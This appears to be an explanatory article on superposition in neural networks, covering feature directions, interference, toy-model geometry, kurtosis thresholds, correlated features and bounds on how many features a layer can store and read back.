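# Superposition in Large Language Models: How Features Share Directions, and What Activation and Weight Statistics Show Across Model Families and Sizes

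## What does it mean for a model to hold more features than dimensions?

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". A layer's dimensions are the numbers that make up its activity at one moment. A layer of 1,000 numbers could represent 1,000 features with one number each. Under superposition it represents more than 1,000, because each feature is a pattern across many of the numbers and the patterns partly overlap. This overlap means that measuring one feature also picks up traces of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a report from the AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its present form. The idea has since shaped much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks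 by taking apart their internal workings.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) compares these vectors to the longitude and latitude of a place on the earth's surface, except that it takes a few thousand numbers instead of two to locate a token in an imaginary "word space".

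This vector, which runs through the whole network, is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds the result of its computation back. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward or MLP block, which works on each token separately. The MLP block multiplies the residual-stream vector by a weight matrix, a grid of numbers learned in training. It then applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result and multiplies by a second weight matrix to return to the residual stream's size. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

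The entries between the two matrices are the neurons, and each has an activation, which is a single number. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector from the second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, a final weight matrix called the output head turns the residual-stream vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

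### Features as directions

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding may rely on a chemical structure no chemist has noticed. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

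How a feature appears in the activations is easier to write down. Let h be the activation vector, with m entries (m is the width), and let there be d features. The linear representation hypothesis, in the form that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give it, is that

h ≈ Σ fᵢwᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, d,

where fᵢ is the value of feature i on this input and wᵢ is its feature direction, a fixed vector of m numbers. Only this last step has to be linear. Whether a text is French may depend on its letters in a very complicated way, but once the network has worked out the answer, it adds the "French" vector in proportion.

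Word vectors gave early evidence that features are directions. Subtracting the vector for France from the one for Paris and adding the one for Italy gives roughly the vector for Rome. Elhage and colleagues also argue that, because the next layer starts with a matrix multiplication, a neuron there can pick out in a single step anything that lies along a direction. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an informal research note, cites some evidence against this view. In an experiment on the image classifier InceptionV1, scaling up one layer's activations changed a label from "cougar" to "fire screen". If only direction mattered, a longer vector should have represented "cougar" more strongly. The note still calls it plausible that linear features account for the vast majority of what networks do.

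### Overlap and interference

On a flat sheet of paper, two arrows drawn from the same point can be at right angles, but a third must lean towards or away from at least one of them. Similarly, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so if an m-dimensional layer has more than m feature directions, some must overlap. The inner product wᵢ·wⱼ measures the overlap between two directions. For arrows of length one, it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide.

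To read feature i, the obvious method is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ. With directions of length one this gives

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the value wanted. The rest is interference, the contribution of other active features whose directions are not perpendicular to wᵢ.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest interesting case, three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has inner product −½. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact. If two features are active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and both features are recovered at half strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is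 active, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

How well this works therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active with a small probability p, a condition called feature sparsity, most inputs avoid the bad cases. Greater width also helps. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions m, so in a space of thousands of dimensions a pair of features can overlap far less than the arrows on the sheet of paper.

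Interference can also be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia text, and found that words that often occur together got directions that point partly the same way. The presence of "December" therefore raises the reading for "Christmas", which is more often right than wrong.

### A definition in two parts

Overlap alone is a poor criterion. One could throw a thousand arrows onto the sheet of paper and they would overlap splendidly, but nobody could get a thousand values back out. The definition that Prieto and colleagues propose, and that Shi and colleagues adopt, therefore has two clauses. A set of features is in superposition if

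1. each feature's direction has a non-zero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. one single decoder, given only h, recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance ε.

The second clause measures recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder's estimate f̂ᵢ explains,

R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ),

and requires R²ᵢ ≥ 1 − ε. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Because the score is an average over inputs, a decoder may fail badly on rare combinations and still pass.

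Two features 80 degrees apart in a plane satisfy both clauses, even though they don't outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the recoverable features per dimension, which they call the packing degree. Only a value above 1 means more features than dimensions.

Whether features appear recoverable can depend on the decoder, as another of their examples shows. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on-off features, each on independently with probability p. One decoder reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It is wrong only when both are on, which has probability p², so it scores 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best *linear* decoder scores exactly ½ however rare the features are, because half the variance of h always comes from the other feature. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition.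 In practice, a concept may still be in the network even if a linear probe trained to find it scores poorly.

### Mixed neurons without overlap

Researchers introduced superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which they had seen respond to several unrelated features. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. A neuron can also be polysemantic when no feature directions overlap, so it is a mistake to use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably, as writers often do.

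Suppose neuron 1 carries feature f₁ and neuron 2 carries feature f₂. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, neuron 1 carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and neuron 2 carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone inspecting them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But rotation preserves the inner products between directions, so the two directions are still at right angles. The features therefore don't interfere, and reversing the rotation recovers both.

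In principle, nothing prevents training from producing such a rotation in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can apply any invertible matrix to a word embedding, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with the neurons' axes. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

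Even without superposition, features may not line up with individual neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives several reasons. Training may stop at a solution that is good enough but untidy, or strongly correlated features may share a neuron. Some tasks also call for neurons that mix features. For example, a small network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], with neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. These neurons look mixed to someone who varies x and y separately, even though the problem has only two dimensions. The note's author has no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

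### Where the idea came from

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that the term "superposition" comes from the theory of linear systems, where the sum of two solutions is also a solution. "Interference" is the same principle applied to waves. Superposition in this sense has nothing to do with quantum entanglement.

The mathematics of superposition predates its application to neural networks. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field worked on in the 1990s, describes a signal as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Compressed sensing, from the following decade, gives conditions for recovering a vector with few non-zero entries from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is nearly the same problem as reading d features from m numbers. But as Elhage and colleagues note, compressed sensing can run a full optimisation for every vector, while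 a network layer has only one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity.

In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued that the vector of a word with several meanings is close to a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and they used sparse coding to separate them. Two years later, the essay *Zoom In* described a car detector in an image model whose output seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and offered superposition as the reason. Elhage and colleagues later demonstrated superposition using very small networks and artificial data, and knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration in a neural network.

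### Describing a distribution

In an artificial setting, the experimenter knows the feature directions and can compute their overlaps. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, but anyone who has the model can record its activations and weights and look at how the values are distributed. Four statistics summarise most of what is useful in these distributions.

The mean μ is the average value. The variance σ², the average of (x − μ)², measures the spread around the mean. Skewness, the average of (x − μ)³ divided by σ³, is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the right. Kurtosis is the average of (x − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴. Because of the fourth power, a value ten standard deviations from the mean counts ten thousand times as much as a value one standard deviation away. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian,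 or bell curve.

| Distribution | Skewness | Kurtosis | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (flat between two limits) | 0 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, exponential tails) | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Multiplying every value by a constant does not change the kurtosis. Sparsity raises it. Suppose a quantity is zero except with probability p, when it is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its variance and fourth moment are both p, so its kurtosis is p/p² = 1/p, or 100 for something active one time in a hundred. Inferring sparsity from high kurtosis is much less safe, since a few extreme values in an otherwise bell-shaped sample can produce the same number.

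### Why it matters for reading a network

When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, so researchers cannot explain the model by labelling each neuron with one concept and following the weights between neurons. In an early attempt at labelling in 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Many researchers gave up on neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of directions from the activations.

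In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he labels a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that people misread the classic examples. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that both images contain. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his new figure as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

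*I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, points out that these numbers measure something different from the 1.7%. Having one main meaning is a looser test than having a short description that predicts most of the variance. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, has a similar complaint because several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

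Other evidence supports Cammarata's view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons output rather than what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have a single or dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

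Superposition would remain even if each neuron stood for exactly one concept. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. The vectors these neurons add to the stream would therefore overlap, and later layers would still have to distinguish each concept from the others.

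## Why does training make features share directions?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. A network with fewer dimensions than features can either leave some features out or let them overlap, which causes interference. Overlap gives the lower loss when the features are rare enough and a nonlinearity follows. The case of two features and one dimension is small enough to check by hand.

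### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two on-off features are each on with probability p, independently, and the layer holds one number. The encoder [1, −1] adds 1 to that number for the first feature and subtracts 1 for the second, which gives the code h = f₁ − f₂ from the previous section. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). With p = 0.05, the results for the four possible inputs are as follows.

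| Features on | Probability | h | Decoder's reading | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Only the last row produces any error. It has probability p² and the decoder misses both features, so the average squared error, or risk, is 2p² = 0.005. Shi and colleagues compare this with giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always answering zero for the second. This is wrong whenever the second feature is on, so the risk is p = 0.05, ten times as high. Sharing has the lower risk whenever 2p² < p, which means p < ½. If the decoder guesses the second feature's average instead of zero, the risk without sharing falls to p(1 − p) and sharing is better only when p < ⅓, but this hardly matters for rare features.

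With this decoder, each feature's recovery score R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), as in the previous section, or about 0.947 at p = 0.05. A linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained for every p, because it has no nonlinearity to cut off the negative readings. The two halves add up to p(1 − p), which equals the risk of dropping one feature and guessing its average, so with a linear decoder, sharing a direction is no better than dropping a feature.

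Features also differ in how much they matter to the task. Suppose an error on the second feature adds v times as much to the loss as an error on the first. Dropping the second feature then gives a loss of vp, dropping the first gives p, and sharing gives (1 + v)p². If v is below 1, sharing gives the lowest loss when p < v/(1 + v). For v = 0.1 this limit is about 0.09, so the two features should share at p = 0.05, but at p = 0.2 the network does better to drop the second. For v = 10 the limit is the same, but above it dropping the first feature gives the lowest loss.

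### A network that learns to share

Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training finds such solutions. Their artificial inputs had d features, each zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features to m numbers and tried to rebuild them:

h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions wᵢ, and b is a bias, a learned constant added to each reading. The network is a "tied" autoencoder, meaning it uses the same direction to write and read each feature. Training minimised the average of Σ vᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i.

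For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. Its loss behaves like

Σ vᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ vⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second grows with every overlap, whatever its sign. The best compromise is to keep the m most important features at right angles and drop the others.

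The ReLU changes the second sum. When a single feature is on, with value 1, the loss becomes

Σ vᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ vⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)².

Negative overlaps now add no error, provided the bias is not positive. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps, though it lowers the output for the active feature. Inputs with two or more active features still cause errors, but their share of the loss shrinks as p falls towards zero with d fixed.

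The results from trained networks matched this reasoning. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs represented the two most important features in one dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. In a larger test with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features shared directions first, and the most important ones did so only when the inputs were very sparse. The linear network represented only the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

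Elhage and colleagues went back to two features in one dimension to map where the outcome changes. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the worst. The second feature got its own dimension, a shared one or none, and the boundaries between these outcomes were fairly sharp. They are sharp because the best solution changes abruptly where the calculated loss curve of one code crosses that of another.

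Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, published alongside the original paper, that shows a fourth outcome in the version without biases. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each, instead of opposite. The network then detects that something is on but does not distinguish between the two features.

Individual neurons also come to serve several features as features become rarer. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the model real neurons by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer, then trained it on ten features with five neurons. When features were on at least half the time, each neuron served one feature. As features became rarer, some neurons took on several while others kept just one. When features were on 4% of the time or less, each feature used a pair of neurons, and five neurons make exactly ten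 pairs. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so a typical run may be less regular.

### Pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra

When all features are equally important and equally rare, the shared directions form regular shapes. A statistic for how much of a dimension each feature gets makes the shapes easy to recognise:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity dimensionality, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call it capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. It equals 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and falls as overlaps grow. A dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention. The capacities of all features add up to at most m.

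For directions of length one, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 plus the squared overlaps with the other features.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Capacity Cᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31, twice; −0.81, twice | 1/(1 + 3/2) = 2/5 |
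| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 |

In every row, the number of features times the capacity equals the number of dimensions, so the features use all of the space. The pentagon holds the most features per dimension, 2.5, but it is the only one of the four with positive overlaps. A small negative bias and slightly longer vectors compensate for these overlaps.

Elhage and colleagues found these fractions in networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. As they made the features rarer, the average share of a dimension per stored feature fell, but it stayed close to ½ over a wide range of sparsity because features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Individual features' shares clustered at the values in the table. Some features also formed a square antiprism, with eight features in three dimensions.

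These shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges that repel one another spread out over a sphere. The resemblance arises because, when all stored features have length one and equal importance and the biases are zero, only the interference term can still change. Minimising that term pushes the features apart on a sphere.

Larger arrangements break up into smaller ones at right angles to each other, so features in different pieces do not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle, with a capacity of 2/3 per feature, and a separate opposite pair, with 1/2 per feature, instead of all five having 3/5. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) builds on this by describing the geometry through the subspaces that features share, and claims to fully characterise the shapes in this toy model.

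The shapes distort when some features are rarer than others. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and made one of them rarer. The other four moved towards it, taking up some of its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature dropped, but training often left the model in the worse arrangement. In other runs, features jumped from one capacity to another partway through training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time. The geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, who suspected that at least part of it was peculiar to their model.

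### Why the threshold is a kurtosis of 3

Rarity is one way to make sharing worthwhile, but Scherlis and colleagues found a more general condition in a model simple enough to solve. Their network does a small computation instead of compressing and rebuilding its input. The target is a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢfᵢ², and the network must approximate it with m neurons that square their inputs, so its output is |Wf|² + b. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis, written κ here. With the best choice of b, the expected loss is

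(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

again with the second sum over i ≠ j.

The first sum penalises giving a feature's square the wrong weight, and κ − 1 appears because it is the variance of fᵢ². The second penalises products such as f₁f₂, which appear in the network's output but not in the target. Each product has variance 1 whatever the kurtosis. Raising the kurtosis therefore increases the penalty for neglecting a feature but doesn't change the penalty for interference.

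The number 3 comes from asking what a little more capacity is worth to feature i. Once |wᵢ| has adjusted to its best value, the reduction in loss per unit of capacity is

2 [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so each additional fraction of a dimension brings less benefit than the last. It is then best to spread capacity over several features until an additional fraction would bring the same benefit for each. If κ is below 3, each fraction brings more benefit than the last, so it is best to give each feature either a full dimension or nothing. If κ is exactly 3, as it is for a Gaussian, each fraction brings the same benefit as the last, and sharing brings no gain.

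Even when kurtosis is high, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions. The optimal solution has a cut-off λ, set so that the capacities add up to m. Features with importance above λ each get their own dimension, those below 2λ/(κ − 1) get no capacity, and those in between share. The upper limit of this sharing range is (κ − 1)/2 times the lower limit.

Sparsity helps features share directions by raising their kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p). At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 36, and features can share directions even if their importance differs by a factor of up to 17.5. When p is above 0.6, the kurtosis is below 3 and no features share directions.

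Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of network with three different nonlinearities. The broad pattern held each time: at low kurtosis, features changed abruptly from dropped to dedicated, and at high kurtosis there was a region of sharing. The compressing network often gave features half a dimension each, in separate pairs, whereas in the squaring network all the sharing features formed one large group. Small separate groups make neurons easier to interpret, because one can choose axes along which each neuron mixes only a few features, while one large group spreads every feature over many neurons.

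The threshold applies to the kurtosis of the features, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. The kurtosis of a neuron's activations is a different quantity, because those activations may combine many features. The formula also describes the best solution to one particular loss, and Shi and colleagues point out that training may not reach it.

### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent. In text they are not, and correlation affects which features end up sharing.

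The simplest case is two features that never occur together. The [1, −1] code fails only when both features are on, so it never fails for such a pair. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks put mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) accounts for how often features occur together in a measure called effective interference. For on-off features with directions of length one, it is the overlap between the directions multiplied by the probability that both features are on, so it is zero for features that never occur together, whatever the angle between them. The measure leaves out the false readings that an active feature causes on inactive ones, which the decoder still has to remove.

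In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that always switched on together took perpendicular directions when the network had enough room. When 20 features in two bundles of ten had to fit into ten dimensions, the features within each bundle were almost perpendicular to one another, and the overlap was between features from different bundles. When the network had less room, it placed correlated features side by side, and if the features were also common, it merged them into a single direction that represented their sum.

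Prieto and colleagues found that side-by-side arrangements can be useful in themselves, as in the "December" and "Christmas" example. Their result differs from Elhage and colleagues' because the data differ. Elhage and colleagues' bundled features switched on together but took unrelated values, so knowing one's strength helped little in predicting the other's. In ordinary text, a few topics account for much of the variation in which words appear, so a network that stores the topics can rebuild many of the words from them.

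How much a network relies on this depends on its width. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle that mirrored the correlations. With six to ten, the networks instead arranged the features in pairs with opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

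The network for Wikipedia text used the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words such as prepositions. With 1,000 dimensions, the month names formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. For the independent features of the [1, −1] code, a linear decoder's R² never exceeds ½.

Words connected with the Beatles show both mechanisms. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone. In real passages, the band's name and its members' surnames all scored above 0.5 because related words raised each other's scores. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be recovered linearly at a threshold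 of 0.5, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also pushed networks towards arrangements that follow the correlations.

Correlations also make the outcome of training more predictable. When features are independent, chance largely determines which ones share directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten networks that differed only in their random starting points, each storing 30 classes in ten dimensions. For every pair of networks, it correlated the angles between classes in one network with the corresponding angles in the other. The average correlation was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.88 when correlations ran through the whole set.

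Activations can form a regular shape even when features don't share directions. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, and a map of the United States appeared in its activations. Each pair of cities occurred only once in the data, so correlations could not explain the map. The network had stored each city's two coordinates.

### Mixed neurons with room to spare

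Mixed neurons can also arise without a shortage of space. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the weights are random, so some neurons happen to respond to two features a little more strongly than other neurons do. Training strengthens these existing responses, so both features can end up on the same neuron while other neurons go unused.

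A rough calculation shows that features could share neurons by chance even when there are ten neurons for every feature. If each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to do so.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* traces the effect to several causes, including regularisation (a penalty added to the loss) and noise in the neurons. A penalty that favours sparse activity, for instance, discourages a feature from spreading over many neurons, so the feature tends to end up on the neuron where it started out strongest. The loss may do nothing to separate two features that end up on the same neuron. If their weights on that neuron have opposite signs and they are rarely active together, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, as it did with the [1, −1]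 code.

Both explanations can be true of the same network. If neurons are mixed because the layer has too few of them to give each feature its own, separating the features means widening the layer or dropping some features. If the mixing is incidental, different starting weights or a different training method might remove it without hurting performance. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of how much performance a network would lose by avoiding mixed neurons.

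Widening the layer can help show whether features share directions by accident or because the layer has too few dimensions. The shortage ends once there are as many dimensions as features, while accidental sharing only gradually becomes less common. Comparing networks trained from different starting points is a weaker test. Accidental sharing should change from run to run, but the arrangement of uncorrelated features also changes when dimensions are short, so differences between runs would not settle which cause is responsible.

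A neuron in a language model that fires for both the financial and river senses of "bank" may simply detect the word before later layers determine its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that standard measures don't distinguish this from superposition, and attributes only a small part of the apparent sharing to real superposition.

### From toy networks to language models

In the toy networks, the experimenter chooses the features, how often each is active and how much each matters. These choices determine whether sharing directions lowers the loss, and nobody knows the corresponding values for a language model.

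The training task also differs from a language model's. Elhage and colleagues' main network has to reproduce every feature's value and is penalized for each error. A language model has to predict the next token, so it can lose any value that doesn't affect its predictions without being penalized. Besides storing features, it computes new ones from them at each layer. Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to compute absolute values while its features were in superposition, and the squaring network of Scherlis and colleagues computes too, but each performs a single simple calculation. Neither has attention or dozens of layers that all write to the same residual stream.

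The particular shapes are the part of the toy results least likely to carry over to language models. Changing the task from compression to squaring replaced the small separate groups with a single large one, and realistic correlations produced circles and clusters. The argument that a network can lower its loss by letting features overlap depends less on such details. It applies where useful features outnumber dimensions, are rarely on together and feed into a nonlinearity. But the toy experiments assume the first of those conditions. Elhage and colleagues chose 400 features and 30 dimensions for their network, so its behaviour doesn't show how many features a language model has.

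## How many features can one layer hold and still read back?

How many features a layer can store depends on what counts as storing. Directions for a million features fit into a few thousand dimensions with little overlap. Reading the features back may take more dimensions, depending on the decoder and on whether it must succeed on every input or only on typical ones. Computing new features from the stored ones has a separate limit, which depends on the number of weights.

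The example in this section is a layer of width m = 4,096, which is common in mid-sized language models, with d = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 100 are active at once.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

If d directions of length one share m dimensions, and d is larger than m, the largest overlap between any two of them satisfies

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))].

This is the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues derive by adding up all the squared overlaps. The inner products of the feature directions form a d × d matrix with ones on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain axes) add up to d, and at most m of them are non-zero because the feature directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues all equal d/m, giving d²/m. The diagonal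 contributes d to this sum, so the squares of the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m. The largest squared overlap is at least the average of these squares.

The three arrows at 120 degrees meet the bound exactly, with overlaps of size ½. For five arrows in a plane, the bound is 0.61 but the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81, so the bound cannot always be reached. In the example layer, the bound is 0.0156, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.1 degrees. When d is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m and hardly depends on d. Going from a million features to a billion raises it by less than 1%. Like the rule that feature capacities add up to at most m, the bound describes only the geometry and does not establish whether a decoder can recover anything.

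### The noise on one reading

Random directions come close to this limit on average. The overlap between two of them has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√m, again 0.0156 here. The largest overlap among the 500 billion pairs, however, would be about 0.11.

Suppose k = 100 features are active, each with value 1, and we read another feature along its direction. Each active feature adds one random overlap, with variance 1/m. The variances sum to k/m, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(k/m), or 0.16. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same estimate.

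Suppose we count a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds ½. With a signal of 1 and noise of 0.16, the noise has to reach 3.2 standard deviations to cause a mistake, which happens about once in 1,500 readings. About 690 of the 999,900 inactive features would therefore pass the threshold on a given input, alongside the 100 that are really active, so most of the features we count as active would be false positives.

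Without the threshold, the readout is even worse when measured by the R² score from the first section. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the total squared error of any linear readout is at least d − m times the variance of one feature. The average R² is therefore at most m/d, which is 0.4% here. This is also why a linear decoder scored exactly ½ with two features in one dimension.

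### Exponentially many directions

The usual argument that a layer can hold very many features relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Under this lemma, a random projection can map N points into a number of dimensions proportional to log N while nearly preserving the distances between them. If the points are the tips of perpendicular arrows, the projected arrows stay nearly perpendicular.

The exponential comes from a random construction. Suppose coin tosses set each entry of d directions in m dimensions to +1/√m or −1/√m. The overlap between two directions is an average of m values of +1 or −1, and the probability that its size exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so if d is below e^(mμ²/4), some sequence of tosses keeps every overlap within μ. For μ = 0.1 and 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the width squares the number,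 to about 780 million. Allowing overlaps of 0.2 at the original width gives 6 × 10¹⁷ directions.

Each pair of these directions is nearly perpendicular, but an activation vector is a sum of many of them, and the overlaps can add up. With overlaps of 0.2, five active features can produce a reading of 1 for an absent feature. Even the three arrows from the first section, which are as far apart as three arrows can be, cancel when all are equally active. Guaranteeing recovery requires limiting both how many features are active and how much each pair overlaps.

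### One fixed linear map

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often run together. Linear representation is the hypothesis from the first section. Linear accessibility means that an inner product with a fixed probe vector vᵢ recovers each feature. They ask how wide a layer must be for both to hold, with

|vᵢ·h − fᵢ| < ε

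for every feature i and for *every* input with at most k non-zero values between −1 and 1.

If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features cause an error below ε, even if all the overlaps have the same sign. Setting μ = ε/k in the coin-toss construction therefore gives an upper limit on the width needed, of order k² log d for a fixed ε. At fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, but doubling k multiplies this width limit by about four.

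Garg and colleagues show that no other choice of directions does much better. They look at the d × d matrix of inner products vᵢ·wⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most m. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair whose inner product exceeds ε/k in absolute value.

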